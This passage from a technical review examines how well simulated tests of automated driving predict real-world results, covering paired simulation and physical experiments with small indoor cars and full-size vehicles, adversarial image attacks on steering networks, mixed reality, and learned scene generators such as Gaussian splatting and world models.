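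The real and re-simulated paths differed by between 5 and 11 on a scale that combines seconds and metres. A value of 5 means that, however the two paths are matched using time shifts of less than 5 seconds, they are at least 5 metres apart at some point. This is a large error for a car that has to stop a few metres from a pedestrian. An engineer cannot tell from a single value whether the difference was mainly in time or in position, or which part of the car or simulator caused it.

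Fremont and colleagues traced the failures to perception, prediction of the pedestrian's movements, and planning. Making the pedestrian look more realistic would therefore have addressed only some of them. Prediction software estimates where a person is going from how that person moves, and a dummy that starts, stops and starts again without shifting its weight or turning its head provides unusually little information for that estimate.

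### Later comparisons with real people and vehicles

Lambertenghi and colleagues report that later work on physical platforms also found that simulated failures only partly carry over. Replacing the dummy with a person would restore the missing reactions, but it would be too dangerous because the car may not stop. Researchers have therefore put people into mixed-reality tests or shown them virtual cars through a headset.

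People may behave differently in a simulator, where the car cannot hurt them. In *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios* (2025), Martín Serrano and coauthors had 18 people cross in front of an automated car at a real crosswalk and in a virtual copy of it. They were more cautious in the virtual version. This matters for models that developers checked against the behaviour of people in a simulator, such as COMMOTIONS. If those people also took fewer risks than they would on a street, the model's pedestrians will step out too rarely, and an adversarial test that can choose only from the model's behaviours will miss some of the dangerous crossings that real people make.

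## The same disturbance tried in simulation and on a physical vehicle

The most direct way to measure the reality gap is a paired test, which applies the same disturbance in a simulator and on a physical vehicle and compares the verdicts. The GoMentum experiment did this with a track dummy, but few others have published both verdicts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 132 compared simulation with reality directly. Only 34 reported a safety outcome such as a collision rate, and 8 reported pass-or-fail or disengagement rates. Several of the most detailed comparisons use small cars on indoor tracks, where a crash costs little.

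### Image filters on a small car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car one-sixteenth the size of a real one. It followed the middle of an 11-metre track at up to 1.4 metres per second. They used a photograph to copy the track in a simulator, and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real camera. They tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, three neural networks that turn camera images into steering angles.

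They disturbed the images in two ways. The first was an extended set of 19 common corruptions, each at five strengths, which gave 285 configurations across the three networks. The second was an adversarial pattern, calculated from a network's internal weights, that pushes the steering to one side when software adds it to each frame. Varying its direction, strength and timing gave 36 configurations. Each configuration ran for one lap in simulation and one on the physical vehicle, for a total of 642 laps.

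Every lap received a severity score. A clean lap scored 0, a lap where the car left the road but recovered scored 2 to 6, and a lap where it left the road for good scored 11 to 15. Leaving the road earlier raised the score.

| Disturbance | Pairs of laps | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | 285 | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
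| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

This is a strict comparison, because two laps that both end in failure count as different if the car leaves the road on different parts of the track. The pass-or-fail verdicts agreed more often, in an estimated 85 per cent of pairs. Of 86 filtered laps that passed in simulation, 61 also passed on the physical car and 25 failed. The physical car passed 79 filtered laps in total, so about 18 of the laps it passed had failed in simulation. A simulated pass was wrong 29 per cent of the time and a simulated failure about 9 per cent, so the greater danger was trusting a simulated pass.

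The results also depended on the type of filter.

| Type of filter | Laps in each world | Failures, simulated | Failures, physical | Severity, simulated | Severity, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance (contrast, brightness, saturation) | 45 | 27 | 38 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Weather (fog, frost, snow, rain) | 60 | 56 | 53 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
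| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

*Totals and average severities for the three networks, calculated from the results for each.*

Luminance filters did far more harm on the physical car than in simulation with two of the three networks. Average severity rose from 5.4 in simulation to 11.2 on the physical car with DAVE-2 and from 7.0 to 12.6 with Chauffeur, but only from 7.9 to 8.5 with Epoch. Weather filters did slightly less harm on the physical car with all three networks. Severity fell from 10.7 to 9.9 with DAVE-2, from 11.2 to 11.1 with Chauffeur and from 13.1 to 12.4 with Epoch. A tester therefore could not correct the simulator's results by multiplying them all by the same factor.

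The weather result is only weak evidence that the simulated and physical tests agree well, because the simulated car failed 56 of its 60 laps and the physical car could hardly have done worse. Milder filters, near the strength at which the car starts to fail, would have been more informative.

Software applied the filters to the physical car's camera images as it drove, just as in the simulator, so the car never drove through real fog or glare. The experiment therefore tests whether a filter affects a physical car the same way it affects a simulated one, not whether the fog filter resembles real fog. The earlier comparison of filtered and real weather images is more relevant to that question, and it found that the fog filter poorly predicted results in real fog.

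The two cars also ran different networks. Stocco and colleagues trained each design twice, once on 30 laps that a person drove on the real track and once on 30 laps in the simulator, so that each network was tested on images like those in its training data. But two networks of the same design can differ in robustness even in the same world, and chance can change the result of a single lap, so the simulator may explain only part of the 42 per cent of pairs with different severities. To find out how much, researchers would have to train several networks for each world and repeat the laps.

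### Steering angles and the path of the car

Before adding any disturbance, the researchers had every network drive 50 laps. The distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but those of the cars' positions on the road were not, so comparing steering angles alone would have missed this difference. The physical car also made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the car's movement could explain these differences.

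In 2023 the same team used the small car again to repeat other researchers' work on whether errors on single images predict failures in a closed loop. They first used a neural network to translate 7,906 real images into the simulator's style, so that each real image and its translation showed nearly the same view. The driving networks' average steering errors on the real and translated images differed by less than 2.5 degrees.

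They then examined the last three seconds before each closed-loop failure and compared the network's steering for each image with a human driver's steering for a similar image. In simulation, the average steering error distinguished failures from clean drives in 94 per cent of scenarios for one network and 100 per cent for the other. On the physical car, the figures were 83 and 86 per cent. This is good evidence that large steering errors precede failures in both settings. However, the team could only choose which three seconds to examine once they knew when a failure had occurred, so the method is better suited to explaining failures than to predicting them.

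### Whether simulation is enough for adversarial attacks

No adversarial pattern did more harm on the physical car than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. They also conclude that simulation overestimates the number of failures, so relying on it alone is risky for anyone deciding what to fix.

| Network | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical car |
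|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Ten of the 32 simulated failures, including all of Chauffeur's, were false alarms. A developer who followed the advice would have spent time protecting Chauffeur from attacks that never took the physical car off the road.

The advice would still save work if a pass in simulation reliably meant a pass on the physical vehicle, but there were only four simulated passes, all with Chauffeur. All four also passed physically, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. DAVE-2 received the maximum severity score on every simulated lap, so its physical laps could not have scored worse. The attack also differed between simulation and the physical test, because the researchers calculated each pattern from the training images of the network it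 targeted.

A newer experiment had the opposite result. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that uses a neural network to follow a track. Their adversary adds noise to up to ten small circles in the camera image, chosen to change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. The search concentrates on the parts of the image that influence the network most. The researchers selected 60 of these disturbances, half of which had made the rover leave the track in simulation. They ran each one twice in simulation and once on the physical rover, then compared each simulated run with the physical one.

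| | Physical rover failed | Physical rover passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover passed | 28 | 31 |

Ninety-five per cent of simulated failures also occurred on the physical vehicle, but 47 per cent of the tests passed in simulation failed on the physical vehicle. Testing these attacks only in simulation would have missed many real failures.

The difference in track shape probably accounts for some of the disagreement. The simulated track was an oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter bends, so the physical rover had less room to recover from a steering error. Sohail and colleagues used different tracks to see whether the attacks worked on more than one layout. The harder physical track would have increased the number of failures that simulation missed, but it would also have made simulated failures easier to confirm.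 Both the 47 per cent and the 95 per cent may therefore be too high as measures of the simulator itself.

The simulation detected 67 per cent of the physical failures, but this figure depends on how the researchers chose the disturbances. They took equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, whereas about 70 per cent of the disturbances that the search produced caused failures in simulation. If they had kept that 70 per cent share, the simulation would have detected about 82 per cent of the physical failures.

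Testers who cannot repeat every simulated pass on a physical car need a way to choose which ones to repeat. Stocco and colleagues used the driving network's uncertainty. They ran each image through the network many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Of the 86 filtered laps that passed in simulation, the 42 with higher uncertainty included 21 of the 25 that failed on the physical car. Repeating only those 42 would have halved the physical testing and missed four failures. They had also tried the car's position on the road as a guide, without success, so the uncertainty method needs to be confirmed on new tests.

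### One obstacle course in four set-ups

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco avoided the problem of separate networks by running the same driving software in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and real tests. They used a Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor, and cameras around the track measured its position to within a millimetre. The car had to follow a lane and avoid two stationary obstacles, with no adversary involved.

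On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections, where the car could detect them early. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and the other just after the bend. A third course, in another room, had a more cluttered background and different lane markings. The researchers tested an end-to-end system and a modular one. The end-to-end system was a neural network trained on about 180,000 camera images from real laps in the first room. The modular system grouped points from the depth sensor into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it.

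| Driving system and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
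| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

*Number of failed runs.*

On the hard course, the end-to-end system passed all of its real runs, while the modular system failed half of its own. Software-in-the-loop testing reported false failures for the end-to-end system and made the modular system look more reliable than it was. A team choosing between them on the simulation results alone would have picked the modular system.

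The end-to-end network's results also reversed between rooms, with the network failing only in simulation in the first room and only in reality in the second. It had learned from real images of the first room, which looked very different from the simulated ones. Simulated and real images of the obstacles scored 0.21 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In the second room, the real background was unfamiliar to the network, and Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid this problem.

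Chance is unlikely to explain the end-to-end system's results on the hard course. If simulated and real runs were equally likely to fail, all five failures would fall in the simulated runs only once in 252 times. Under the same assumption, all four of the modular system's failures would fall in the real runs about 4 per cent of the time. But these are repeated runs of a single course, so they do not show how often simulation and reality would disagree on other courses.

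### Sensing errors and motion errors

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed its perception software and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs of the hard course, and the gap between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This points to perception as the cause and suggests that the problem did not appear in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data. The test does not identify the particular sensor fault, because even a perfect sensor could not provide as much information as the true positions. For example, the planner may have known about an obstacle before it came into view around the bend.

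The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate. The researchers sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars and measured the results.

| Measurement | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in a three-second drive | 2.87 m | 3.74 m |
| Turning radius to the left | 1.79 m | 0.98 m |
| Turning radius to the right | 1.14 m | 0.98 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.16 m |

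*Averages over several throttle or steering settings.*

The simulated car turned equally tightly in both directions, while the real one turned much less tightly to the left. An adversary searching this simulator for dangerous left-hand bends would miss some, because the simulated car could take bends too tight for the real one. The paper also reports a lower average speed for the simulated car, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance it covered in the same time.

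Most of these errors nearly disappeared in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, as expected, because those tests used the same physical car as the real ones. The comparison therefore mainly checks whether the car responds consistently to the same commands. Its responses were not perfectly consistent, as its braking distance was 5 centimetres longer than in the real tests, a larger error than the simulated car's 2 centimetres.

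Making the car's motion correct did not fix the end-to-end system's test results. On the hard course, the system still failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs because it still received simulated images. The modular system, when given true obstacle positions, followed nearly the right path even though the simulated car's motion was still inaccurate. Errors in sensing therefore mattered more than errors in motion on this course. However, the car was moving at about walking pace, and its control software could correct small deviations. Motion errors could matter much more on a slippery road, where tyres reach the limit of their grip.

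### Why mixed reality agreed best

In the mixed-reality tests, the simulator drew only the obstacles, and a program pasted them into the live camera image. For the depth sensor, the program used the shorter of the real and simulated distances at each pixel. The end-to-end network therefore received mostly real images of a familiar room, and it passed the hard course, as it had in reality. In the second room, where the image again included the real background, the network failed, as it had in reality. On the hard course, its mixed-reality path differed from its real path by 0.30 metres, compared with 3.25 metres for software-in-the-loop testing.

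For the modular system, mixed reality produced the same number and types of failure as the real tests, with two collisions and two lane departures, and the collisions occurred at the same obstacle. The matching obstacle is more convincing than the matching totals, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing produced two failures in eight runs, which is not significantly different from four, but the collision involved the other obstacle.

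The modular system's failures recurred even though the depth readings from the obstacles were simulated. This suggests that real sensor noise elsewhere in the scene contributed to the failures. The program keeps whichever reading is closer to the car, so a false reading in front of a virtual obstacle is kept.

Images from mixed reality had a similarity score of 0.93 with the corresponding real images. Most of their pixels came from the same real camera, so the score is a poor measure of how realistic the virtual obstacles looked. The virtual obstacles' positions were also less accurate at a distance. With two obstacles side by side, the overlap between boxes drawn around the virtual and real obstacles, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 at 40 centimetres to 0.29 at 160 centimetres. On a road, where a pedestrian may be 30 metres away, a small error in the camera's estimated angle could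 shift a virtual pedestrian by a large part of a body's width.

These results support using mixed reality to add solid objects to a real scene. They do not show that it works for adding fog or glare, which would change most of the image and leave little of the real sensor data.

### Paired tests with full-size vehicles

Paired tests of adversarial disturbances on full-size vehicles are rarer and smaller. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) presents PARAPET, a tool for testing protections against attacks. In its example, an adversary prints a pattern on a stop sign and raises, lowers or tilts the sign so that a car's detector misses it. The protection compares the output of two detectors with a map of known stop signs and alerts the driver to a suspected attack. In 150 simulated attempts, the adversary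 found no sign that defeated this protection.

The researchers then printed three of the simulated signs at full size, one each with a low, average and high score for the adversary. They scored the signs again using a vehicle with a camera in a parking lot. The scores changed, in one case from 0.68 in simulation to 0.82 in reality, but the ranking stayed the same.

Unlike the filters on the Donkey Car, these disturbances were physical objects in front of a real camera, but the evidence is still weak. Three items fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and these three were chosen to be far apart. Part of the agreement also follows from the scoring, because signs that people are less likely to notice score higher. That part of the score depends on the strength of the pattern and the position of the sign, which were meant to be the same in simulation and on the vehicle. Since none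 of the attacks had succeeded in simulation, the experiment could not test whether a simulated failure recurs on the road. Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that disturbances that work in simulation probably work in practice, but three scores are not enough to support that.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that a ranking of driving policies in simulation also held on a full-size vehicle. The policies had learned to drive in CARLA using a precise overhead map of their surroundings. With a rougher map computed from a single camera, even the best policy completed only 8 of 30 simulated runs, but it still outperformed the others on the real vehicle. The result suggests that simulation can help a developer choose between policies even when it poorly predicts how well any of them will perform.

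Differences in speed can make a simulated and a real run look less alike than they are. In the J-turn experiment described earlier, the simulated Mini reached 12.8 metres per second and the real one only 5.6. Chandra Shekar and colleagues found that measures of the path's shape could be compared directly, but that rates of turn had to be adjusted for speed. On a given curve, the rate of turn is proportional to speed, and sideways acceleration is proportional to the square of speed. Scaled to the real car's speed, the simulated sideways acceleration of 17.0 metres per second squared becomes about 3.3, which lies between the two real values of 1.6 and 4.9. The same adjustment widens the gap in body roll, from the real car rolling about nine times as far as the simulated one to nearly fifty times as far. This supports the researchers' view that the simulated suspension is faulty.

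### What small indoor cars can show about road vehicles

A small car cannot match a full-size one in every respect, because different effects depend on size in different ways. At 1.4 metres per second on a bend of 1 metre radius, the Donkey Car has a sideways acceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared. A full-size car on a bend 16 times as large has the same acceleration at 5.6 metres per second, or 20 km/h, so the small car represents slow driving in terms of tyre forces.

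For delays, the small car's speed corresponds to much faster driving in a full-size car. Its camera takes 21 images per second, so the car moves about 7 centimetres between images. Relative to its size, this is like a full-size car moving 1.1 metres, which at the same camera rate means driving at about 80 km/h. A test with the small car can therefore exaggerate the effect of a slow camera or processor while hardly testing the tyres. Driving it faster would make the tyre forces more realistic for a road car at speed but would exaggerate the effect of delays even more.

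Weather does not scale down easily either. Fog would have to be 16 times as dense to reduce the contrast of an obstacle 1.6 metres from the small car as much as ordinary fog does for one 26 metres from a full-size car. A visibility of 50 metres on the road would correspond to about 3 metres in the room. Raindrops would have to be one-sixteenth of their natural width, but drops that small fall much more slowly and scatter light differently.

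The depth sensor in the four-set-up experiment had a range of 5 metres, and production cars usually have better steering and more sensors than the test vehicles. Both indoor tracks also lacked traffic, sunlight and slopes. The percentages from these experiments, such as the 58 per cent of filtered laps with matching severity, are therefore poor estimates for road vehicles.

Small cars are more useful for finding out why simulated and real results differ. Researchers can let them crash repeatedly, replace one part of the system at a time and rerun the course, which would be expensive and dangerous with a full-size car. The end-to-end network's problem with simulated images does not depend on the size of the car, so it could also affect a road vehicle whose software learned from real images. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial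 simulators, but of a different magnitude.

Researchers could test that expectation by running the same paired tests on a small car and a full-size one and checking whether the verdicts disagree in the same situations. In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76 studies used full-size vehicles and 9 used small vehicles or robots, but only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

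## Test scenes made by learned generators

The indoor-track tests suggested that a driving network trained on real images can fail in a simulator only because the simulated images look different from those it was trained on. To avoid this problem, developers are replacing hand-built graphics with generators, which are programs trained on recordings to imitate camera or lidar data. One group of generators translates simulated data into a realistic style, a second rebuilds a recorded street in 3D, and a third, called world models, produces new video or lidar data from a road layout and a written description.

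| Method | What it learns | What a tester can change | Off the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | How real images or point clouds look as a group | Anything in the underlying simulator | The simulator computes the new view and the network restyles it |
| Reconstruction | The shapes and colours of one street | The car's route and the positions of road users | Blur and gaps appear within a few metres |
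| World model | How driving scenes look and change | Layout, traffic, weather and light | The model invents a plausible view |

### Translating simulated data

*Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make simulated images or lidar point clouds look real. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One alters the simulated images, and the other learns to distinguish the results from real photographs. The simulated and real images can show different streets, so training doesn't require a matching photograph for each simulated scene.

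The first network learns to make its images resemble real ones as a group, which can conflict with preserving the content of each image. Suppose pedestrians appear in 30 per cent of the simulated images but 5 per cent of the real foggy photographs. The second network can then treat a pedestrian as a sign of a simulated image, and the first can make its images pass as real by removing pedestrians. If the car then hit a pedestrian who had been removed from its camera images, the test would wrongly record a failure of the car. CycleGAN, a widely used method, reduces this risk by training another network to turn each result back into the original. However, that network may be able to restore a pedestrian from traces too faint for the car's detector to pick up.

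Diffusion models can also translate images, and most recent world models use them. In training, a program mixes a real sample *x*₀ with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) ε.

The factor *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, and a network learns to estimate the noise ε from *x*ₜ. To generate new data, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. A simulated image, a map or a text prompt can steer each step.

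### Rebuilding a recorded street

Reconstruction methods fit a 3D model to the recordings from a drive. A neural radiance field is a network that gives the colour and density of every point in the street. Gaussian splatting, which is usually faster, represents the street as a large number of soft-edged coloured blobs. To compute a pixel, the program blends the blobs along the camera's line of sight from front to back:

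*C* = Σ *c*ᵢ αᵢ Π(1 − αⱼ), where the product covers all blobs *j* in front of blob *i*.

Here *c*ᵢ is a blob's colour and αᵢ its opacity. The program adjusts the blobs until the computed images match the recorded ones.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same blobs to simulate lidar. On recorded lidar sweeps not used in the fitting, the median error in distance was about 8 centimetres, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 2.85 metres. Both figures would be possible if, for example, 2 per cent of the points were wrong by 20 metres. An adversary could end up choosing the few places with such errors.

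A tester can remove a recorded car, add a pedestrian or send the test car along a new route. Weather is harder to change because the colours of the blobs include the light on the day of the recording, and AETHER does not model weather. When the test car leaves the recorded path, its camera also views surfaces that were recorded poorly or not at all, which causes blur and holes in the images. Li and colleagues trained a second network to repair these flaws, using pairs of poor and real images. They then measured how well two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, detected objects.

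| Images | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| Reconstructed, on the recorded path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| Reconstructed, 3 metres to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

*Mean average precision; higher is better.*

UniAD was also tested in a re-implementation of UniSim, a simulator from the company Waabi. It scored 0.107 on the recorded path, but this is weak evidence about Waabi's own software.

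AETHER marks a moment of a test as trusted if the driving network keeps at least 90 per cent of the detection score it had on the reconstructed path and the car points within 10 degrees of its recorded direction. The limit on sideways distance from the path was 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD. The flag is useful, but it compares detection scores with those on the reconstruction, so UniAD can be in a "trusted" position with a score 36 per cent below its score on real images.

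Li and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of four driving networks and counted 78 per cent of the moments as trusted. Only 64 per cent of the test cars' at-fault collisions happened in those moments, so these collisions were about twice as frequent per moment in untrusted positions. Poor images may have caused some of them, but a car that had strayed from its path may also have been in trouble already. Leaving out the repair network changed whether the car collided in 10 to 15 per cent of episodes, a larger share than changed between repeated runs of the same set-up.

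Recorded traffic causes another kind of false alarm. When other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, 195 of 656 episodes ended in a collision that was not the test car's fault, nearly always because another vehicle hit it from behind. When the traffic braked for the test car, 9 episodes ended that way. Li and colleagues have not tested whether the braking traffic behaves like real drivers.

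### World models

A world model can show a street that nobody has recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving video from 15 countries. The model starts from a single camera image and generates the next frames from its own earlier frames, a text prompt and a map that shows lane lines, signs and a box for each road user. A conventional simulator moves the boxes and the test car, while the world model supplies the camera images. A tester can move a pedestrian by moving its box and change the weather by editing the prompt and the first image.

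Basant and colleagues found that as the car moved away from the recorded path, realism fell sharply in reconstructed video but much less in generated video. They measured how closely the video resembles real driving video in general, so their results cannot establish whether a parked van that the model puts round a corner was really there.

The model generates video in blocks, and in its closed-loop tests the driving software could revise its plan only once every 533 milliseconds. The car in the foggy crossing would travel 6.2 metres in that time. If the car detected the pedestrian at the last safe moment, waiting for the next block could by itself cause a collision.

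A world model may also fail to draw what the map contains. NVIDIA's November 2026 report, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, gives F1 scores from an automatic check of how well the objects in generated video match those on the map. The report's two driving models scored 0.91 and 0.85 for vehicles but only 0.39 for pedestrians. If missing and invented pedestrians were equally common, the check found 39 per cent of the pedestrians on the map. Some mismatches may come from the check or from errors in the maps, which software had derived from recordings. Testers should still confirm that a generated pedestrian is visible in the images before counting a collision with it as a failure.

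### Weather words and lidar returns

The Cosmos models also generate lidar data. They learned from about 988,000 driving recordings, which a vision-language model captioned from the camera images. The models learn which lidar patterns tend to accompany words such as "rain", but they contain no formula for how fog weakens a laser.

NVIDIA's researchers tested the effect of the weather wording in captions by generating one highway scene in ten kinds of weather, changing only the sentence about the weather. They used the same three random seeds, which determine the model's random choices, for each kind of weather. For each run, they measured the share of the 230,400 positions in a lidar sweep that contained a valid return, averaged over 31 sweeps.

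| Weather in the prompt | Share of valid returns | Average strength of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.587 | 0.128 |
| Drizzle | 0.480 | 0.097 |
| Rain | 0.434 | 0.078 |
| Hurricane | 0.476 | 0.081 |
| Fog | 0.478 | 0.169 |
| Snow | 0.543 | 0.157 |
| Sandstorm | 0.541 | 0.158 |

*Averages over three seeds, for seven of the ten conditions.*

In this scene, the weather words clearly affected the lidar data. Rain removed about a quarter of the returns, many of them from the road near the car, and fog suppressed returns from beyond 50 metres. Every run with rain, drizzle or fog had fewer returns than the sparsest sunny run.

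However, the researchers compared these runs only with the model's own sunny runs, not with measurements in real rain or fog. Elsewhere, the Cosmos report compares generated sweeps with real ones, but it does not give separate scores for each kind of weather. The changes therefore seem realistic only because they resemble the effects of wet roads and fog described earlier. The experiment does not show whether real rain would remove 26 per cent of the returns on that highway, or much more or less. The prompts also specify no rainfall rate or visibility, so a tester cannot tell which real conditions to compare the runs with.

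Some of the results are hard to reconcile with physics. A hurricane removed no more returns than drizzle, and a sandstorm removed hardly any, probably because the training data contain many drives in drizzle and few or none in hurricanes or sandstorms. The average strength of the returns rose in fog. Fog weakens the return from any given surface, but the average could still rise if the fog removed mostly weak returns. Comparing the same surfaces in fog and sun would show whether the result is correct.

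Changing the weather also changed the shape of the scene. Where a weather run and the sunny run with the same seed both had a return, the distances differed by 2.8 to 5.1 metres on average. Sunny runs with different seeds differed by 5.9 to 6.7 metres, so NVIDIA describes the geometry as comparatively stable. Much of the difference between weather and sunny runs may come from the edges of objects, where a slight shift replaces a near surface with a distant one. Even so, real rain does not move fixed objects such as guard rails. If a car crashes after an adversary changes "sunny" to "rain", the tester cannot be sure whether the rain or the changed geometry was responsible.

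The experiment used the slower of the two Cosmos driving models, which generates whole clips at once. Closed-loop tests need the streaming model, whose lidar data are less accurate. Human raters judged that 91 per cent of the slower model's videos showed the weather in the prompt, compared with 81 per cent of the streaming model's. An adversarial test that uses the streaming model could therefore record that a vehicle passed in fog when the images showed no fog. NVIDIA states that separate closed-loop validation is needed to establish whether the models are useful for testing driving software.

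### Learning weather from real lidar recordings

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *WeatherGen*, did compare generated lidar data with recordings made in real bad weather. They trained a diffusion model first on clear sweeps with weather effects added by a simple program, then on real recordings from Seeing Through Fog, the dataset used in the earlier Clear2Fog tests. That dataset has between about 200 and 3,000 sweeps for each kind of weather. For the comparison, they used other recordings from the same dataset.

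| Weather | Physics-based simulator | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 106 | 59 |
| Rain | 301 | 86 |
| Dense fog | 319 | 314 |

*Distance between generated and real point clouds, as measured by a neural network; lower is better.*

WeatherGen came much closer to real snow and rain than the physics-based simulators did, but it was hardly better in fog. Part of its lead may come from having also learned the characteristics of this dataset's sensor and roads, rather than from simulating weather better.

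The real recordings made a large difference. For heavy snow, the distance was 245 when the model learned only from simulated weather, which was worse than the physics-based simulator. It was 148 when the model learned only from the small set of real recordings, and 59 when it learned from both. A generator trained without real examples of a condition may represent that condition less accurately than a physics-based simulator does.

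Wu and colleagues also tested whether the generated data help a detector in real weather. They replaced 256 of 3,469 clear training sweeps with generated ones.

| Training data | Dense fog | Heavy snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sweeps only | 16.3 | 28.1 | 33.7 |
| With the best physics-based simulator | 17.4 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| With WeatherGen | 17.7 | 31.0 | 36.0 |

*Detection scores in real weather, for objects up to 80 metres away; higher is better.*

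The gains over the best simulator are small. In dense fog, the best simulator was one designed for snow. Training with the fog simulator by Hahner and coauthors gave a score of 14.6, lower than training on clear sweeps alone. As with Clear2Fog, better training results are weak evidence that the simulated weather is realistic.

WeatherGen produces single sweeps of invented scenes, and the researchers had to label the objects in them by hand. It is therefore not yet a tool for adversarial testing. An adversary could not use it to add fog to a chosen crossing and then thicken the fog as a car approached.

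### Driving on generated and real roads

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of real and simulated driving with a full-size car. They recorded a 450-metre residential street in Munich with a Volkswagen research car, then rebuilt the street in CARLA, including the parked cars. A neural network steered three runs at a constant 20 km/h in each of three settings: the real street, the CARLA copy, and the same copy with camera images from Gaussian splatting.

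The network completed all three real runs and all three with splatting. With CARLA's own images, it failed every time after about a fifth of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by hitting a car. These failures were false alarms caused by the plain graphics, and the realistic images removed them. Even with splatting, though, the driving only loosely matched the real runs. The car spent 67 per cent of its run outside the corridor that the real runs kept to, by half a metre on average, which matters on a street narrowed by parked cars. Its steering was also about a quarter less jittery than in reality.

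The experiment could not show whether splatting reproduces real failures, because the real car never failed. Three passes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test had no moving traffic and no disturbances, so it supports using splatting to reproduce a street the developer has just recorded, but not to simulate an adversary's changes to that street.

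Comparisons that rank several driving systems are larger but less direct. Basant and colleagues ran four driving policies through 501 scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NVIDIA's reconstruction software. The policies ranked in the same order both times by total collisions and road departures, and NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing policies.

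That conclusion is too strong, because the reference was a reconstruction rather than real driving on a road. The test also counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path. Three of the four policies were the same network with four, two and one cameras, so almost any reasonable simulator would rank them in that order. The fourth policy, which performed best, was a modified version of OmniDreams.

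*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports a road test of a similar claim. The test compared two versions of a driving policy that had scored 0.861 and 0.904 in NAVSIM. This simulator scores planned paths on recorded data and generates no new images. In all six pairs of runs on a full-size vehicle, the higher-scoring version drove further before a person had to intervene. If the versions were equally good, that would happen once in 64 times. The higher-scoring version averaged 51.6 metres on a 144-metre route, compared with 41.2 metres for the other. A simulator without generated images can therefore also identify the better of two policies, even when neither can finish the route.

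Developers also report results that outsiders cannot assess. For example, *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that training in a world model improved real driving, based on qualitative improvements that the company's own road testers noticed.

### When an adversary asks for rare scenes

World models appeal to testers mainly because they can simulate events missing from driving records. Waymo (2026) says its world model can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, events its fleet has never recorded. The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well. Waymo also claims the model stays realistic on routes where splatting breaks down. The Decoder noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement.

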